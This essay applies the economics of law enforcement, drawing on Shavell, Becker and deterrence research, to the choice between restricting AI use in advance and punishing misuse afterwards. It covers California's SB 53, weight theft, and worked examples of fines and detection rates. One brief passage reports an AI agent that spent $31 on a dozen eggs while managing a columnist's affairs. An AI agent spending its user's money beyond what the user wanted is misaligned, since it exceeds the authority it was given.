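# When detection and punishment after the fact can replace upfront restriction in AI governance

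## What is the difference between restricting an act in advance and punishing it afterwards?

A town can keep people from polluting its reservoir by fencing it off, or it can leave the banks open, watch them, and fine the polluters it catches. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, uses this example in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (2003). He leans towards the fence because polluters may be hard to catch and a fence may cost much less than posting police around the shore. For driving, he favours punishing bad behaviour afterwards, because seating a police officer beside every driver to prevent bad turns would be absurdly expensive.

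An upfront restriction blocks an act, or requires permission for it, before it happens, while an after-the-fact sanction imposes a penalty once somebody has found the act or its harm. Lawyers call the two approaches *ex ante* and *ex post*. Both can be used in the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), which covers the laws, company rules and technical controls used to limit the harm AI does. A company can build a chatbot that refuses to help anyone break into a computer network, or it can let the chatbot answer and leave the police to deal with intruders. A government can require companies to get permission before they release a powerful model, or it can allow the release and make them pay for any damage. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) finds that AI research has gone further with prevention than with what comes afterwards, and that questions of compensation, responsibility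 and liability remain poorly worked out.

The two methods also burden different people. A fence keeps out anglers and walkers who would have done no harm, whereas a fine falls only on those whom the town catches. Shavell similarly argues that if the state cannot tell which gun carriers will threaten somebody, it may do better to punish those who brandish a gun than to stop everyone from carrying one. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) argue in *Mapping AI Policy* that prevention requires lawmakers to predict harms and that, because AI has so many uses, they risk forbidding too much. They add that waiting for harm lets society learn from it, but the early victims are hurt before the law acts and must then seek compensation through courts that may be slow and expensive.

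### Before the act, after the act, after the harm

Sanctions can come at two different moments, so Shavell distinguishes three times at which the law can step in.

Restricting an act in advance usually means preventing it outright. Examples include putting up a fence, refusing a company the authority to run a nuclear power plant, and using force to stop a shooting. An AI model also restricts in advance when a user asks for instructions for making a weapon and the model refuses to provide them.

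The law can also impose a sanction after an act whether or not harm has followed, which is called an act-based sanction. A person who shoots at somebody and misses still faces punishment, and a hotel that operates without the required sprinklers pays a fine even if it never has a fire. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, includes a sanction of this kind for AI. Its main duties apply to companies that train the largest models and have annual revenues above $500 million (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). They must write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. A company that breaks its own plan faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, even if nobody was hurt (Counsel Stack, *California § 22757.15*, 2025).

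The law can also wait until harm has occurred, as it does in most lawsuits for injury. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the examples of a passer-by struck by rubble from a dynamite blast and a neighbour whose hand is bitten off by a pet tiger. Both can claim compensation even if the blaster or the tiger's owner took reasonable precautions, because the law treats blasting and keeping a tiger as abnormally dangerous. Weil compares developing the most advanced AI to these activities. A lawsuit against an AI company whose product has injured someone is a harm-based sanction, because there would be no case without the injury.

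A rule that merely forbids an act is easy to mistake for an upfront restriction. A stop sign does not physically stop a car, and a driver who ignores it gets a ticket afterwards, so Shavell counts the ticket as a sanction. Safety regulation uses both methods. Requiring a restaurant to pass an inspection before it opens is a restriction, and penalizing it for badly marked exits is a sanction. SB 53 relies mainly on its penalty, although it sets out duties in advance and so looks like upfront control. A company does not have to wait for a state agency to approve a model before releasing it.

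Whether a response comes before or after an act also depends on which act one means. Shavell's scheme assumes a single act, though he acknowledges that real conduct often comes in steps, as when a person brandishes a gun and then fires it. An officer who takes the gun away in between has responded to the brandishing and prevented the shooting. Misuse of AI can also happen in steps. Someone asks a model for malicious code, receives it, and runs it against a hospital a week later. If the company closes the account on the day of the request, it is responding to the request after the fact but may still prevent the attack.

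### What detection can achieve

Suppose an AI company notices a user halfway through building a hacking tool with its model. It can cut off the conversation so that the tool remains unfinished (interruption), close the account so that the user cannot try again there (incapacitation), and report the user to the police in the hope that other people hear of the arrest and decide against trying (deterrence). Debates about monitoring often fail to distinguish these effects, although a system may achieve one well and another hardly at all.

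Research on policing shows why this distinction matters. In *Deterrence, Criminal Opportunities, and Police*, Nagin, Solow and Lum distinguish two police roles. As "sentinels", officers stand where a crime might happen, and a would-be thief who sees them doubts that the theft can succeed. A thief who fails gains nothing and risks arrest, so the power to interrupt a crime also deters it. As "apprehension agents", officers arrive after the crime is over. An arrest cannot undo the crime, though it may take a repeat offender off the streets and may discourage others. Nagin and colleagues find good evidence that visible police presence reduces crime, especially when officers concentrate on the places with the most crime. They find only a few studies suggesting that arrests themselves deter crime. This evidence concerns street crime and may not carry over to computer networks, but it is a reason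 to ask whether a proposed AI monitor could interrupt an act or only identify the culprit afterwards.

Shavell's *Economic Analysis of Public Law Enforcement and Criminal Law* (2003) defines incapacitation as preventing a class of harmful acts by barring someone from the activity that makes them possible. Examples include voiding a dangerous driver's licence, closing a restaurant that serves spoiled food and, most familiarly, imprisonment. Incapacitation does not depend on what the offender knew or feared beforehand, whereas deterrence works only if the person knows about the sanction and takes it into account, and only if the authorities can impose it. The threat of a fine does little to deter someone with no money, and the same is true of a long prison term for someone who is dying.

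Deterrence and incapacitation also justify penalties of different sizes. When most offenders escape, deterrence requires a heavier penalty for the few who are caught. A low chance of being caught is no reason to incapacitate someone for longer, because the proper length depends on how much harm that person would do if left free. In principle, incapacitation does not even require an offence, since a past offence is only evidence of future danger. An account ban is therefore close to an upfront restriction on one person, imposed because of something that person did.

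Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, applies after the harm, but much of its purpose is to prevent harm. A company that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to avoid them, so Curl and Rozenshtein describe liability as both responsive and preventive. Economists tend to stress prevention. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compares liability and safety regulation as two ways to control the risk of accidents. ARI's report on harms by AI agents, *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), discusses a no-fault scheme alongside liability. The scheme would pay victims quickly without deciding who was to blame. It could serve victims well but still give companies little reason to take care, unless careless companies had to pay more into it.

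### Four kinds of actor

Legal enforcement needs a defendant whom a court can identify, reach, and compel to pay or serve a sentence. Curl and Rozenshtein note that many harms involving AI come from actors who do not fit that description, such as foreign adversaries, anonymous wrongdoers and autonomous AI systems. Whether sanctions are enough may therefore depend on who commits the act, and four kinds of actor raise different problems.

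A user is a person who sends requests to an AI model, usually through a company's website or app. Restrictions on users include refusals by the model and identity checks before access. Sanctions include closing the account and, for serious offences, prosecution. The company that runs the model often both restricts users in advance and polices them afterwards, and the state gets involved later, if at all.

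The weight thief steals the model itself. Training an AI model consists largely of adjusting its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. A thief can copy the weights like any other file. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model, and the company that trained it can no longer stop the thief by closing an account. The restriction here is security that keeps the weights from leaving the company's computers. SB 53 requires large developers to cover this security in their plans. A sanction would be prosecuting the thief or penalizing a foreign government that ordered the theft.

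An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running code, sending messages or buying things, with little step-by-step direction from a person. Curl and Rozenshtein describe how AI programming tools developed from assistants that completed a line of code into agents that write programs with minimal human oversight. ARI cites *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler, who let an agent manage his affairs and found that it had spent $31 on a dozen eggs. A restriction would make the agent ask its user before it pays for anything. Alternatively, the user could read the record of what it bought afterwards, seek a refund, and then correct the agent or withdraw its access to the credit card. It is less clear what would count as punishing the agent itself, and a sanction might have to fall on the person or company that put it to work.

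The developer is the company that trains a model. The deployer is the organisation that puts it to use, and may be a different company, such as a bank that builds a customer-service assistant on another company's model. A restriction on developers might be a licence, or a safety test that a model must pass before release. Sanctions afterwards include fines for breaking safety rules and damages for injuries. Developers have names, addresses and assets, so they are easier to find and sanction than an anonymous user or a foreign spy. However, even a large developer might be unable to pay for the worst harm its models could do.

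### What it means for sanctions to replace a restriction

Most societies both restrict acts in advance and punish them afterwards. Restaurants, for example, must install sprinklers and may still be sued after a fire. Shavell argues that societies use both methods because each covers gaps in the other. An inspector can check for sprinklers but cannot watch every storage closet for oily rags, and the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter a restaurant with hardly any assets. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) shows formally that using liability and regulation together is generally better than relying on either alone.

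It would therefore be misleading to ask which method is better on its own. The useful question concerns the next step: given the sanctions that are already available, is it worth adding the restriction? Sanctions can replace a restriction when adding the restriction would cost more than the harm it would still avert. In symbols, let *H*₁ be the expected harm with sanctions alone, *H*₂ the expected harm with sanctions and the restriction together, and *C* the cost of the restriction. Sanctions are enough when

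*C* > *H*₁ − *H*₂.

The cost *C* includes the price of the fence and the value of the harmless and useful activity that the restriction stops, minus anything the restriction saves on enforcement. The test does not require sanctions to eliminate harm, because the restriction may not be worth having even when *H*₁ is well above zero.

Invented figures for the reservoir show how the test works. Suppose patrols and fines leave pollution that does $30,000 of damage a year, and a fence would reduce the damage to $5,000. The fence would cost $40,000 a year, including upkeep and lost fishing, but avert only $25,000 of harm, so the town should rely on fines. Now suppose the patrols catch hardly anyone and the damage without a fence is $100,000 a year. The same fence would avert $95,000 of harm, so the town should build it.

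## When does the economics of law enforcement favour sanctions over restrictions?

A town that chooses fines over a fence still has to decide how large the fine should be and how many patrols to pay for. The economist Gary Becker developed the modern theory of that choice in a 1968 essay, reprinted as *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974). He treats offenders as people who weigh their options like anyone else and commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from spending the same time and effort on something else.

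Suppose that an offence brings an income *Y*, that the chance of conviction is *p*, and that the punishment is as bad as losing an amount of money *f*. The offender's expected satisfaction, which economists call utility, is

*p* · *U*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) · *U*(*Y*),

where *U* converts money into satisfaction. For someone who cares only about the average outcome, the offence pays if the gain is larger than *p* × *f*. That product, the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of suffering it, is the expected sanction.

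Becker then asks how much enforcement would minimise society's total loss from crime. That loss includes the harm offences do (less whatever the offenders gain), the expense of catching and convicting people, and the expense of punishing them. Extra patrols reduce the harm but add to the expense, so the total loss is usually lowest when some offences go undeterred. A fine adds little to the loss because it only transfers money, whereas prison takes years from the prisoner and makes taxpayers pay for guards and buildings.

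### How large a fine has to be

Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Public Enforcement of Law*, give the standard rule that a fine should equal the harm divided by the probability of detection, or *h*/*p*. If an act does $1,000 of harm and the authorities catch 25% of offenders, the fine should be $4,000. The expected fine is then $1,000, the full amount of the harm. The fine should also cover any public cost of collecting it, so a collection cost of $200 would raise it to $4,200.

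The 25% has to be the chance that the offender pays. If an agency notices half of all offences but can identify the offender in only half of those cases, *p* is 25%, not 50%.

Under this rule, a person who gains more than $1,000 from the act will still commit it. This is acceptable in the theory because the offender's gain counts as a benefit to society. Counting the gain makes sense for a factory that causes a little pollution while making a useful product, but less sense for a swindler. Polinsky and Shavell note that if such gains were left out, more acts would be treated as undesirable, and sanctions and enforcement would increase, but little else in the theory would change.

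### Why a huge fine cannot make up for poor detection

Under this rule, the town can raise the fine from $4,000 to $10,000, cut detection from 25% to 10%, and save on inspectors while keeping the expected fine at $1,000. Becker extends this reasoning to conclude that, if offenders care only about the average outcome, the cheapest policy is to catch almost nobody and impose an enormous penalty on the few who are caught. If this worked, weak detection would be only a small obstacle to policing AI through sanctions.

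Raising fines to make up for low detection fails mainly because people cannot pay more than they have. Suppose an act does $1,000 of harm and the offender owns $2,000. Even a fine that takes everything has an expected value of only $500 at 25% detection and $200 at 10%, so somebody who stands to gain $600 will go ahead. To bring the expected fine up to $1,000, the authorities would have to catch half of all offenders. An offender who owns only $500 would remain underdeterred even if the authorities caught everyone.

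The expected fine can match the harm an offender causes only up to the offender's wealth multiplied by the probability of detection. For an offender who has $100,000 and a 25% chance of being fined, that limit is $25,000. Sanctions therefore deter small harms more easily than large ones, even when the same patrol detects both.

Prison can add to the penalty once an offender has no money left to pay fines, and Polinsky and Shavell recommend using fines first because they are cheaper. But Becker observes that judges and juries may refuse to convict if the punishment seems too harsh, so raising the penalty can lower the chance of imposing it. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, add that offenders often choose between a lesser and a greater harm. If kidnapping already carries the maximum penalty, there is no further penalty to deter the kidnapper from killing the victim.

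Attitudes to risk further complicate trading detection for severity. Shavell compares a 20% chance of losing $1,000 with a 40% chance of losing $500. The expected loss is $200 in both cases, but a person who dislikes risk will fear the larger, rarer penalty more, while a person who enjoys risk will respond more to the higher chance of being caught. Theory alone therefore cannot show that a tenfold increase in the penalty can offset a tenfold drop in detection, and evidence is needed on how real offenders respond.

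### Four considerations

Becker assumes that society will use sanctions and works out how to set them. Shavell compares sanctions with safety regulation in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* and identifies four considerations: who knows more about the risk, whether the responsible party could pay for the harm, whether that party would be sued, and what each method costs to run.

Sanctions have an advantage over restrictions when the people creating a risk understand it better than the government does. Shavell gives the example of a homeowner who chops down a tree and hits a neighbour's garage. No agency could know much about the danger of that particular tree, so it makes sense to leave the decision to the homeowner and require payment for any damage. Restrictions have the advantage if a government knows that an insecticide causes cancer and its users do not, because people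 cannot respond to the threat of paying for a harm they do not expect. Even then, Shavell points out, the government might simply tell them. An AI company may partly resemble both the homeowner and the insecticide users, since it knows its own model well after months of testing, but a government may know more about the people trying to misuse it.

A party is more likely to escape a lawsuit when the harm it causes is hard to trace. The owner of a garage hit by a falling tree knows whose tree it was, but a lung cancer patient may never learn whether the cause was a workplace, medical X-rays or neither. Shavell adds that some harms appear only after many years, and others are spread so thinly that no victim would find it worthwhile to sue. In all these cases the responsible party pays less than the harm it causes, which strengthens the case for regulation.

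Sanctions usually cost less to administer than restrictions. Inspectors have to check everyone, including the great majority who would never have an accident, whereas courts act only after harm occurs. If the threat of liability prevented all accidents, there would be no court cases, but inspectors would still have to be paid.

### When the party responsible cannot pay

A party is judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay for the harm it might cause. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, shows that someone with $30,000 will treat liability for $100,000 the same as liability for $30,000, because they can lose at most $30,000 either way.

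This distorts decisions about whether to take on a risky activity and how much to spend on safety. An electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear power plant that is not worth the risk of causing billions of dollars in losses. It might also spend too little on the plant's safety. Insurance could in principle correct the mistake of building the plant, because the premium would reflect the full danger, but a judgment-proof party has little reason to buy insurance. If the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for liability that the person would never have had to bear.

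The problem is milder under a negligence rule, which makes a party pay only if it took too little care. Taking enough care then removes the threat of liability altogether, rather than just making an accident less likely. This stronger incentive can lead a party to be careful even when its assets are somewhat less than the harm it could cause. But negligence is harder for courts to apply. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) notes that under strict liability, where the party pays however careful it was, a court needs to measure only the harm. Under negligence, it must also determine how much care was appropriate and how much the party took.

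Governments can also require people to have assets or insurance before they take part in a risky activity. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, considers a person with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. The expected harm is $10,000, but the person's expected liability is only $1,000. If required to buy $500,000 of cover, the person would pay $5,000 in premiums, and so would face much more of the expected cost when deciding whether to go ahead. If the insurer can observe how careful its customers are, cover also gives them more reason to be careful. Reducing the chance of an accident by a tenth of a percentage point would save this person $500 in premiums, compared with $100 of expected liability without insurance.

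Insurance weakens the motive to take care if the insurer cannot observe how careful the policyholder is, because the insurer will pay for the accident. An insurance requirement also excludes people who cannot afford the premium, including some whose activity would do more good than harm. The requirement is itself an upfront restriction, because nobody may start without cover. Sanctions can therefore require some advance control to work against people with few assets, though this control is milder than a ban.

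### Liability and regulation in numbers

*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* brings most of these considerations together. In the model, Shavell lets each party choose how much to spend on care, *x*. Greater care lowers *p*(*x*), which here stands for the probability of an accident and not of detection. An accident does harm *h*, which differs from party to party. Society would like each party to minimise the total of its spending on care and the harm it can expect to cause, *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. A party that faces only the threat of a lawsuit minimises something else:

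*x* + *p*(*x*) · *q* · min(*h*, *y*).

Here *q* is the chance that a lawsuit follows an accident, *y* is the party's assets, and min(*h*, *y*) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. If a lawsuit is certain and the party can pay in full, this total equals society's, and liability produces the right amount of care. Otherwise the party behaves as if the harm were smaller than it is. For example, a party that could do $100,000 of harm but has $60,000 in assets and a 50% chance of being sued acts as though the harm were only $30,000.

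Regulation avoids this problem because a party must meet the required standard of care before it may operate, however poor it is. But the regulator in the model cannot tell which parties are dangerous, so it has to impose one standard on everyone. The best standard it can choose is the level of care that suits the average party. As a result, the safest parties take too much care and the most dangerous take too little.

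In Shavell's example, *h* is equally likely to be any whole number of thousands of dollars from $10,000 to $100,000. The formula *p*(*x*) = *e*^(−0.1*x*), under which every additional $10 of care cuts the probability of an accident by about 63%, reproduces Shavell's published standards. A party should keep spending until another dollar of care saves only a dollar of expected harm:

1 = 0.1 · *e*^(−0.1*x*) · *h*, so *x* = 10 · ln(*h*/10).

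The best single standard, based on the average harm of $55,000, is $86.12. The ideal amount for an individual party ranges from $69.08 for the safest to $92.10 for the most dangerous.

The formula gives a party's spending under liability alone when *q* · min(*h*, *y*) replaces *h*. The party that could do $100,000 of harm but acts as though $30,000 were at stake spends $80.06 instead of $92.10. Spending $12.04 less raises the chance of an accident from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 3,000.

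Shavell compares three combinations of assets and chance of suit. The table gives the average cost of care plus expected harm per party, calculated from the formula. If every party took the ideal amount of care, this average would be $94.62.

| Assets and chance of suit | Liability alone | Standard alone | Both | Best standard when using both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 and 90% | $94.73 | $96.12 | $94.73 | $70 |
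| $70,000 and 65% | $96.17 | $96.12 | $96.04 | $76 |
| $60,000 and 50% | $99.44 | $96.12 | $96.12 | $86.12 |

With assets of $80,000 and a 90% chance of suit, liability comes within 11 cents of the ideal, while the standard misses it by about $1.50. With $60,000 and 50%, liability misses by almost $5 and the standard is clearly better. Shavell reports that liability also wins at $70,000 and 65%, but by the formula the standard is five cents better. Because parties know their own risks, liability can beat a uniform rule even when incentives are somewhat weakened, but it loses this advantage as parties become poorer or harder to sue.

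### Why using both often works better

A party subject to both methods must meet the standard and can still be sued if it causes harm. In the case with $70,000 and 65%, adding liability lowers the best standard from $86.12 to $76. This standard raises the care taken only by parties that could do less than about $31,000 of harm, since the threat of a lawsuit already makes the others spend more than $76. The regulator can ask less of everyone because liability makes the more dangerous parties do more than the standard requires.

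Using both saves only eight cents over the standard alone in this case, and makes almost no difference with $80,000 and 90%. With $60,000 and 50%, liability is too weak to push any party above $86.12, so it adds nothing. At the other extreme, if every victim sued and every party could pay, a standard would add nothing to liability.

The choice between sanctions and restrictions can depend on what the regulator knows. Shavell adds to the example a component of harm that only the regulator can observe and that may be $0, $10,000 or $20,000. The parties assume the average, $10,000. If they have assets of $80,000 and face a 90% chance of suit, the regulator should require $70 of care when the hidden component is $10,000 and $81 when it is $20,000. When it is $0, the regulator should set no standard, because the parties already take more care than they need to. A restriction is thus most useful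 when the authorities have good reason to think that people underestimate a danger.

Schmitz (2000), in *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, objects that Shavell's result depends on courts repeatedly setting damages too low. If only 65% of injurers face a suit, courts could multiply damages by 1/0.65 to make up for those who escape, as the *h*/*p* rule prescribes. Schmitz proves that if courts do this and all parties are equally rich, combining liability with regulation is never better than using the better of the two alone. For example, in Shavell's case with $70,000 and 65%, the higher damages would reduce the average cost under liability to $95.56, which is lower than the cost of either the standard or the combination in the table.

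However, Schmitz also finds a reason to use damages and a standard together that does not depend on errors by the courts. If some parties are rich and others poor, the threat of damages can guide the rich while a standard holds the poor to a minimum level of care. A regulator could apply the standard only to the poor, but the law may not allow it to treat people differently according to their wealth. This mix of rich and poor seems closer to the situation in AI, where a rule may have to cover both a very large company and a start-up with hardly any assets.

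Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, reach a similar conclusion from uncertainty about the law. Under a negligence rule, a court decides only after an accident how much care would have been enough. According to an earlier version, Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), firms take too little care if they have little idea how much the court will require, because an extra dollar of care then hardly changes their chances in court. If they can predict the standard fairly well, they take slightly too much care, to make sure they meet it.

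A minimum standard helps when it is uncertain what courts will count as reasonable care, and makes matters worse when it is predictable. Kolstad and colleagues give genetic engineering as an example of the first case and car accidents as an example of the second. AI probably belongs with genetic engineering for now, because it is new and courts have had little time to settle the question. Kolstad and colleagues also find that the minimum standard should normally be lower than the ideal level of care, because liability will push firms to take more care than the standard requires.

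Schmitz points out that a regulator in their model could require the ideal level of care, which would make liability unnecessary. The model therefore shows that a restriction can make up for uncertainty in a system of sanctions, but explaining why society should keep the sanctions still requires Shavell's assumption that the regulator is poorly informed.

### Punishing the act instead of the harm

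One way to make sanctions work against people with few assets is to impose them before any harm occurs. Shavell considers an act that earns a person $50 but has a 10% chance of causing $1,000 of harm. The expected harm is $100, which exceeds the gain. If the sanction is imposed only after harm occurs, the person will pay only one time in ten and needs assets of at least $500 to be deterred, since 10% of $500 is $50. If a $100 penalty is instead guaranteed for the act itself, assets of $50 are enough.

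Act-based sanctions require more information, however. To set a penalty for a dangerous act, an agency must estimate both how likely harm was and how bad it would have been, whereas a court ruling after an accident can observe the damage. Polinsky and Shavell add that either kind of sanction may be easier to enforce, depending on the activity. Checking whether a shipping company maintains its oil tanks may be simpler than finding out which ship leaked, but a speeding driver who causes a crash is easier to catch than one who does not.

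The advantage of the act-based sanction in Shavell's example therefore depends on catching the act. If an agency notices only half of such acts, the person needs assets of $100 to be deterred. If it notices one in ten, the figure rises to $500, the same as when the law waits for harm and always traces it. In general, an act-based sanction can deter poorer people than a harm-based one if

chance of catching the act > probability of harm × chance of tracing the harm.

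For a rare harm, the right-hand side is very small, so even patchy monitoring of the act may be better than waiting for a victim to sue. This is an argument for act-based penalties like those in California's SB 53.

### An illustrative test

The considerations above can be combined into a rough test for comparing sanctions with a restriction. It is an illustration with invented figures, not a formula from the literature. It begins with the people whom sanctions can deter. They will desist if

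detection × attribution × sanction > gain,

where detection is the chance that somebody notices the act and attribution is the chance of then identifying the person responsible well enough to impose the sanction.

Undeterrable actors, whose behaviour the available sanctions do not change, will go ahead anyway. They may have nothing to lose, live beyond the reach of the courts or pay no attention to the consequences. Detection can still limit what they do if it comes early enough to interrupt them. The harm that remains under sanctions is

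undeterrable actors × share not interrupted × harm from each.

A restriction works on everyone, whether or not they fear punishment, but some attempts get past it and it also blocks lawful uses. Its cost is therefore

attempts that get past × harm from each + lawful benefits lost.

Suppose that 1,000 people want to use an online service for fraud, and that each successful fraud costs its victims $10,000 and earns the offender $6,000. Monitoring detects half of the attempts, always in time to stop them, and investigators identify the offender in 60% of those cases. Since half of all attempts fail, the expected gain from an attempt is $3,000. The chance of punishment is 50% × 60%, or 30%, so any sanction worth more than $10,000 outweighs that gain. If monitoring led to the same punishments but did not stop any fraud, the sanction would have to be worth more than $20,000.

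Setting the sanction only just above that threshold would be unwise. Shavell describes an act that brings a gain of $1,000 and does $1 million of harm. If the court tries to take away the gain but estimates it at $950, the offender still profits by $50. A penalty based on the harm leaves far more room for error.

Suppose the sanction is large enough to deter everyone who can be deterred, and that 10% of the 1,000 would-be offenders cannot be. Those 100 people try, monitoring stops half of them, and the 50 who succeed cause $500,000 of harm. Now suppose the service relies only on a restriction that stops 90% of attempts. All 1,000 people try, and the 100 who get past cause $1 million of harm, on top of any burden the restriction places on lawful users. Sanctions do better here because they deter 900 people from trying, even though the restriction stops a much larger share of attempts.

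The result depends heavily on the share of people who can't be deterred. If the restriction cost lawful users nothing, the two methods would be equal at 20%, because 200 people would then try despite the sanctions and 100 would succeed. The result also depends on the threat remaining credible. If the sanction fell below the $10,000 line, all 1,000 people would try, monitoring would stop half, and the harm would rise to $5 million. Real offenders differ in what they stand to gain, so the change would be more gradual, but a system that relies on deterrence can get much worse when enforcement weakens. The figures leave out the cost of monitoring and of maintaining the restriction, and they apply better to many separate losses that money can repair than to a single catastrophe.

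A service that already has sanctions only has to decide whether to add the restriction. If the restriction stops 90% of the 100 undeterrable people too, 10 get past it, and monitoring stops 5 of those. The remaining harm falls from $500,000 to $50,000, so the restriction is worth adding if it costs less than $450,000. But people who ignore sanctions may also be unusually determined to get around restrictions. If the restriction stopped only half of them, it would avert $250,000 of harm.

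The answer may then depend on small losses to many people. If the service has a million lawful users and each loses 50 cents' worth of use to the restriction, the total loss is $500,000 and the service should rely on sanctions. If each loses 40 cents' worth, the restriction is worth adding if it stops 90% of the undeterrable people, but not if it stops half.

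## How reliably must offenders be detected and identified?

Becker's case for rare but enormous penalties assumes that offenders care only about the average outcome. Real offenders seem to care more about the chance of being caught than about the size of the penalty. The criminologist Daniel Nagin surveyed the evidence in a 2013 essay. The National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Department of Justice, summarized the essay for policymakers in *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), whose first point is that the certainty of being caught deters far more than the punishment does.

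Other reviews reach similar conclusions. Britain's College of Policing cites a 2009 analysis by Pratt and others, which pooled 40 studies and supported the view that certainty deters, whatever punishment follows. The Sentencing Council's *Reconceptualising the effectiveness of sentencing*, written for England and Wales, finds no robust evidence that harsher sentences add to deterrence. Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, concludes that the risk of sanctions often shapes behaviour, and treats the perceived certainty of sanctions as central.

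### Certainty and severity

*Deterrence*, a later review by Nagin, relies heavily on five studies of the threat of prison. Lee and McCrary searched Florida crime records for a sudden drop in offending at 18, when people become subject to the adult courts' heavier penalties, and found a drop too small to distinguish from zero. Hjalmarsson found that young American men put the chance of jail for car theft 5.2 percentage points higher once they legally became adults, but found no convincing change in the crimes they admitted to. Raphael and Ludwig found no apparent effect from longer federal sentences for gun crime in Richmond, Virginia.

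California's "three strikes" law, which threatens 25 years or more in prison for a third conviction, did somewhat better. Helland and Tabarrok found that people with two qualifying convictions were arrested about 20% less often than similar people with one. However, the extra prison years probably cost far more than the avoided crimes would have.

The strongest effect came from the study with the mildest punishment, a randomised trial by Weisburd, Einat and Kowalski of people who had not paid court-ordered fines. It found that an imminent threat of jail, even for a short time, gave them a powerful reason to pay. Nagin concludes that adding years to an already long sentence deters very little, whereas a short and nearly certain punishment can deter a good deal. A punishment that is nearly certain therefore need not be harsh to deter, as long as it is unpleasant.

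Even swift and certain punishment does not reliably deter. HOPE, a programme that began in Hawaii, punishes every probation violation with an immediate but short stay in jail. *Revisiting the effectiveness of HOPE/swift-certain-fair supervision programs* (Pattavina, Long and colleagues, 2024) cites negative evidence on it from an earlier evaluation by Lattimore and colleagues. NIJ also quotes Nagin's observation that deterrent effects range from none to seemingly very large.

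One possible reason why certainty matters more than severity is that arrest itself does harm. People who are arrested can lose their job and the respect of friends and family, whatever sentence the court later imposes. Suppose an offender has a 10% chance of arrest, which would bring a $1,000 fine and informal losses worth $4,000. The expected loss is $500. Doubling the fine raises it to $600, but doubling the chance of arrest raises it to $1,000. If this explanation is right, certainty may matter less for anonymous offences online, since someone who loses a throwaway account loses no standing.

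### Two Danish studies of detection

Most research on certainty looks at police numbers, which affect an offender's chance of capture only indirectly. *The Effects of DNA Databases on the Deterrence and Detection of Offenders* (Anker, Doleac and Landersø, 2021) measures detection directly. In May 2005, Denmark allowed police to take DNA from anyone charged with an offence that carried a maximum sentence of at least 18 months. By October, the share of charged people added to the national DNA database had risen from 4% to almost 40%.

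Anker and colleagues compared people charged before the change with people charged after it, allowing for trends over time. Registration in the database cut the chance of a new conviction within a year by 6.5 percentage points, or 42%, from a baseline of 15.3%.

Convictions alone could not show how far crime had fallen, because the database also helped police solve crimes. To separate the two effects, Anker and colleagues looked at charges brought within three weeks of a crime. These could not have come from a DNA match, because police could expect to wait four weeks for a laboratory to analyse a sample from a crime scene. If these quick charges became rarer, people must have been committing fewer crimes. Slower charges reflected both the fall in crime and the extra help from DNA.

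Over three years, registration prevented about 0.52 crimes per person, against a starting level of 1.63, so crime fell by about 32%. The share of crimes for which the police identified an offender rose from about 40% to 45%, a relative increase of about 12%. Dividing 32 by 12 gives about 2.7, so a 1% relative rise in the chance of detection, such as from 40% to 40.4%, reduced crime by about 2.7%.

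Detection thus had a large effect even though it was far from certain. But people in the database still committed about 1.1 crimes each over the three years. A 45% chance of identification may be enough if the goal is to reduce burglary, but far too low if even one offence is intolerable. The effect was also stronger for people facing their first charge, whose reconvictions within a year fell by 71%, compared with 30% for those with earlier charges.

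Everyone in the study knew whether the police had taken their DNA, and detection was already fairly common, so the result is little evidence of what would happen if a system went from catching 1% of offenders to catching 2%. The result fits Nagin's view of certainty. In Denmark, a rise of five percentage points in the chance of identification cut crime by about a third, while in Hjalmarsson's study a similar rise in the perceived chance of jail made no clear difference. The two groups were quite different, however.

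Detection of income tax evasion is close to certain when a third party reports the income. Danish employers and banks tell the tax authority what they have paid people, and the authority can compare these figures with tax returns. For *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) selected more than 40,000 taxpayers, and the authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half. They found almost no evasion on income that a third party had reported, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer had reported.

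The following year, the authority sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people from both halves. Both the letters and the earlier audits led people to declare more self-reported income. Neither affected income reported by third parties, where there was hardly any evasion to deter. The random letters are better causal evidence than the comparison between types of income, since self-employed people may differ from employees in other ways. Still, both results suggest that Danes pay tax on their wages mainly because they cannot hide that income.

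The tax authority can deter employees from underreporting their wages with occasional audits and ordinary penalties because employers report those wages separately, and employees cannot change the reports. A cloud company's log of who rented its computers could serve the same purpose in AI governance if it records the relevant information and customers cannot change it.

### How false accusations weaken deterrence

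A high chance of punishment for the guilty deters nobody if the innocent face the same chance. Anyone deciding whether to offend has to compare the two, so the strength of the threat is

(chance of punishment if guilty − chance of punishment if innocent) × sanction.

Suppose the sanction is $10,000 and a guilty person has a 40% chance of receiving it. If the authorities never punish innocent people, offending raises a person's expected penalty by $4,000. If innocent people face a 10% chance of punishment, offending adds only 30 percentage points to the risk and raises the expected penalty by $3,000. If innocent people also face a 40% chance, offending doesn't raise the expected penalty at all, so the threat has no deterrent value, however large the sanction.

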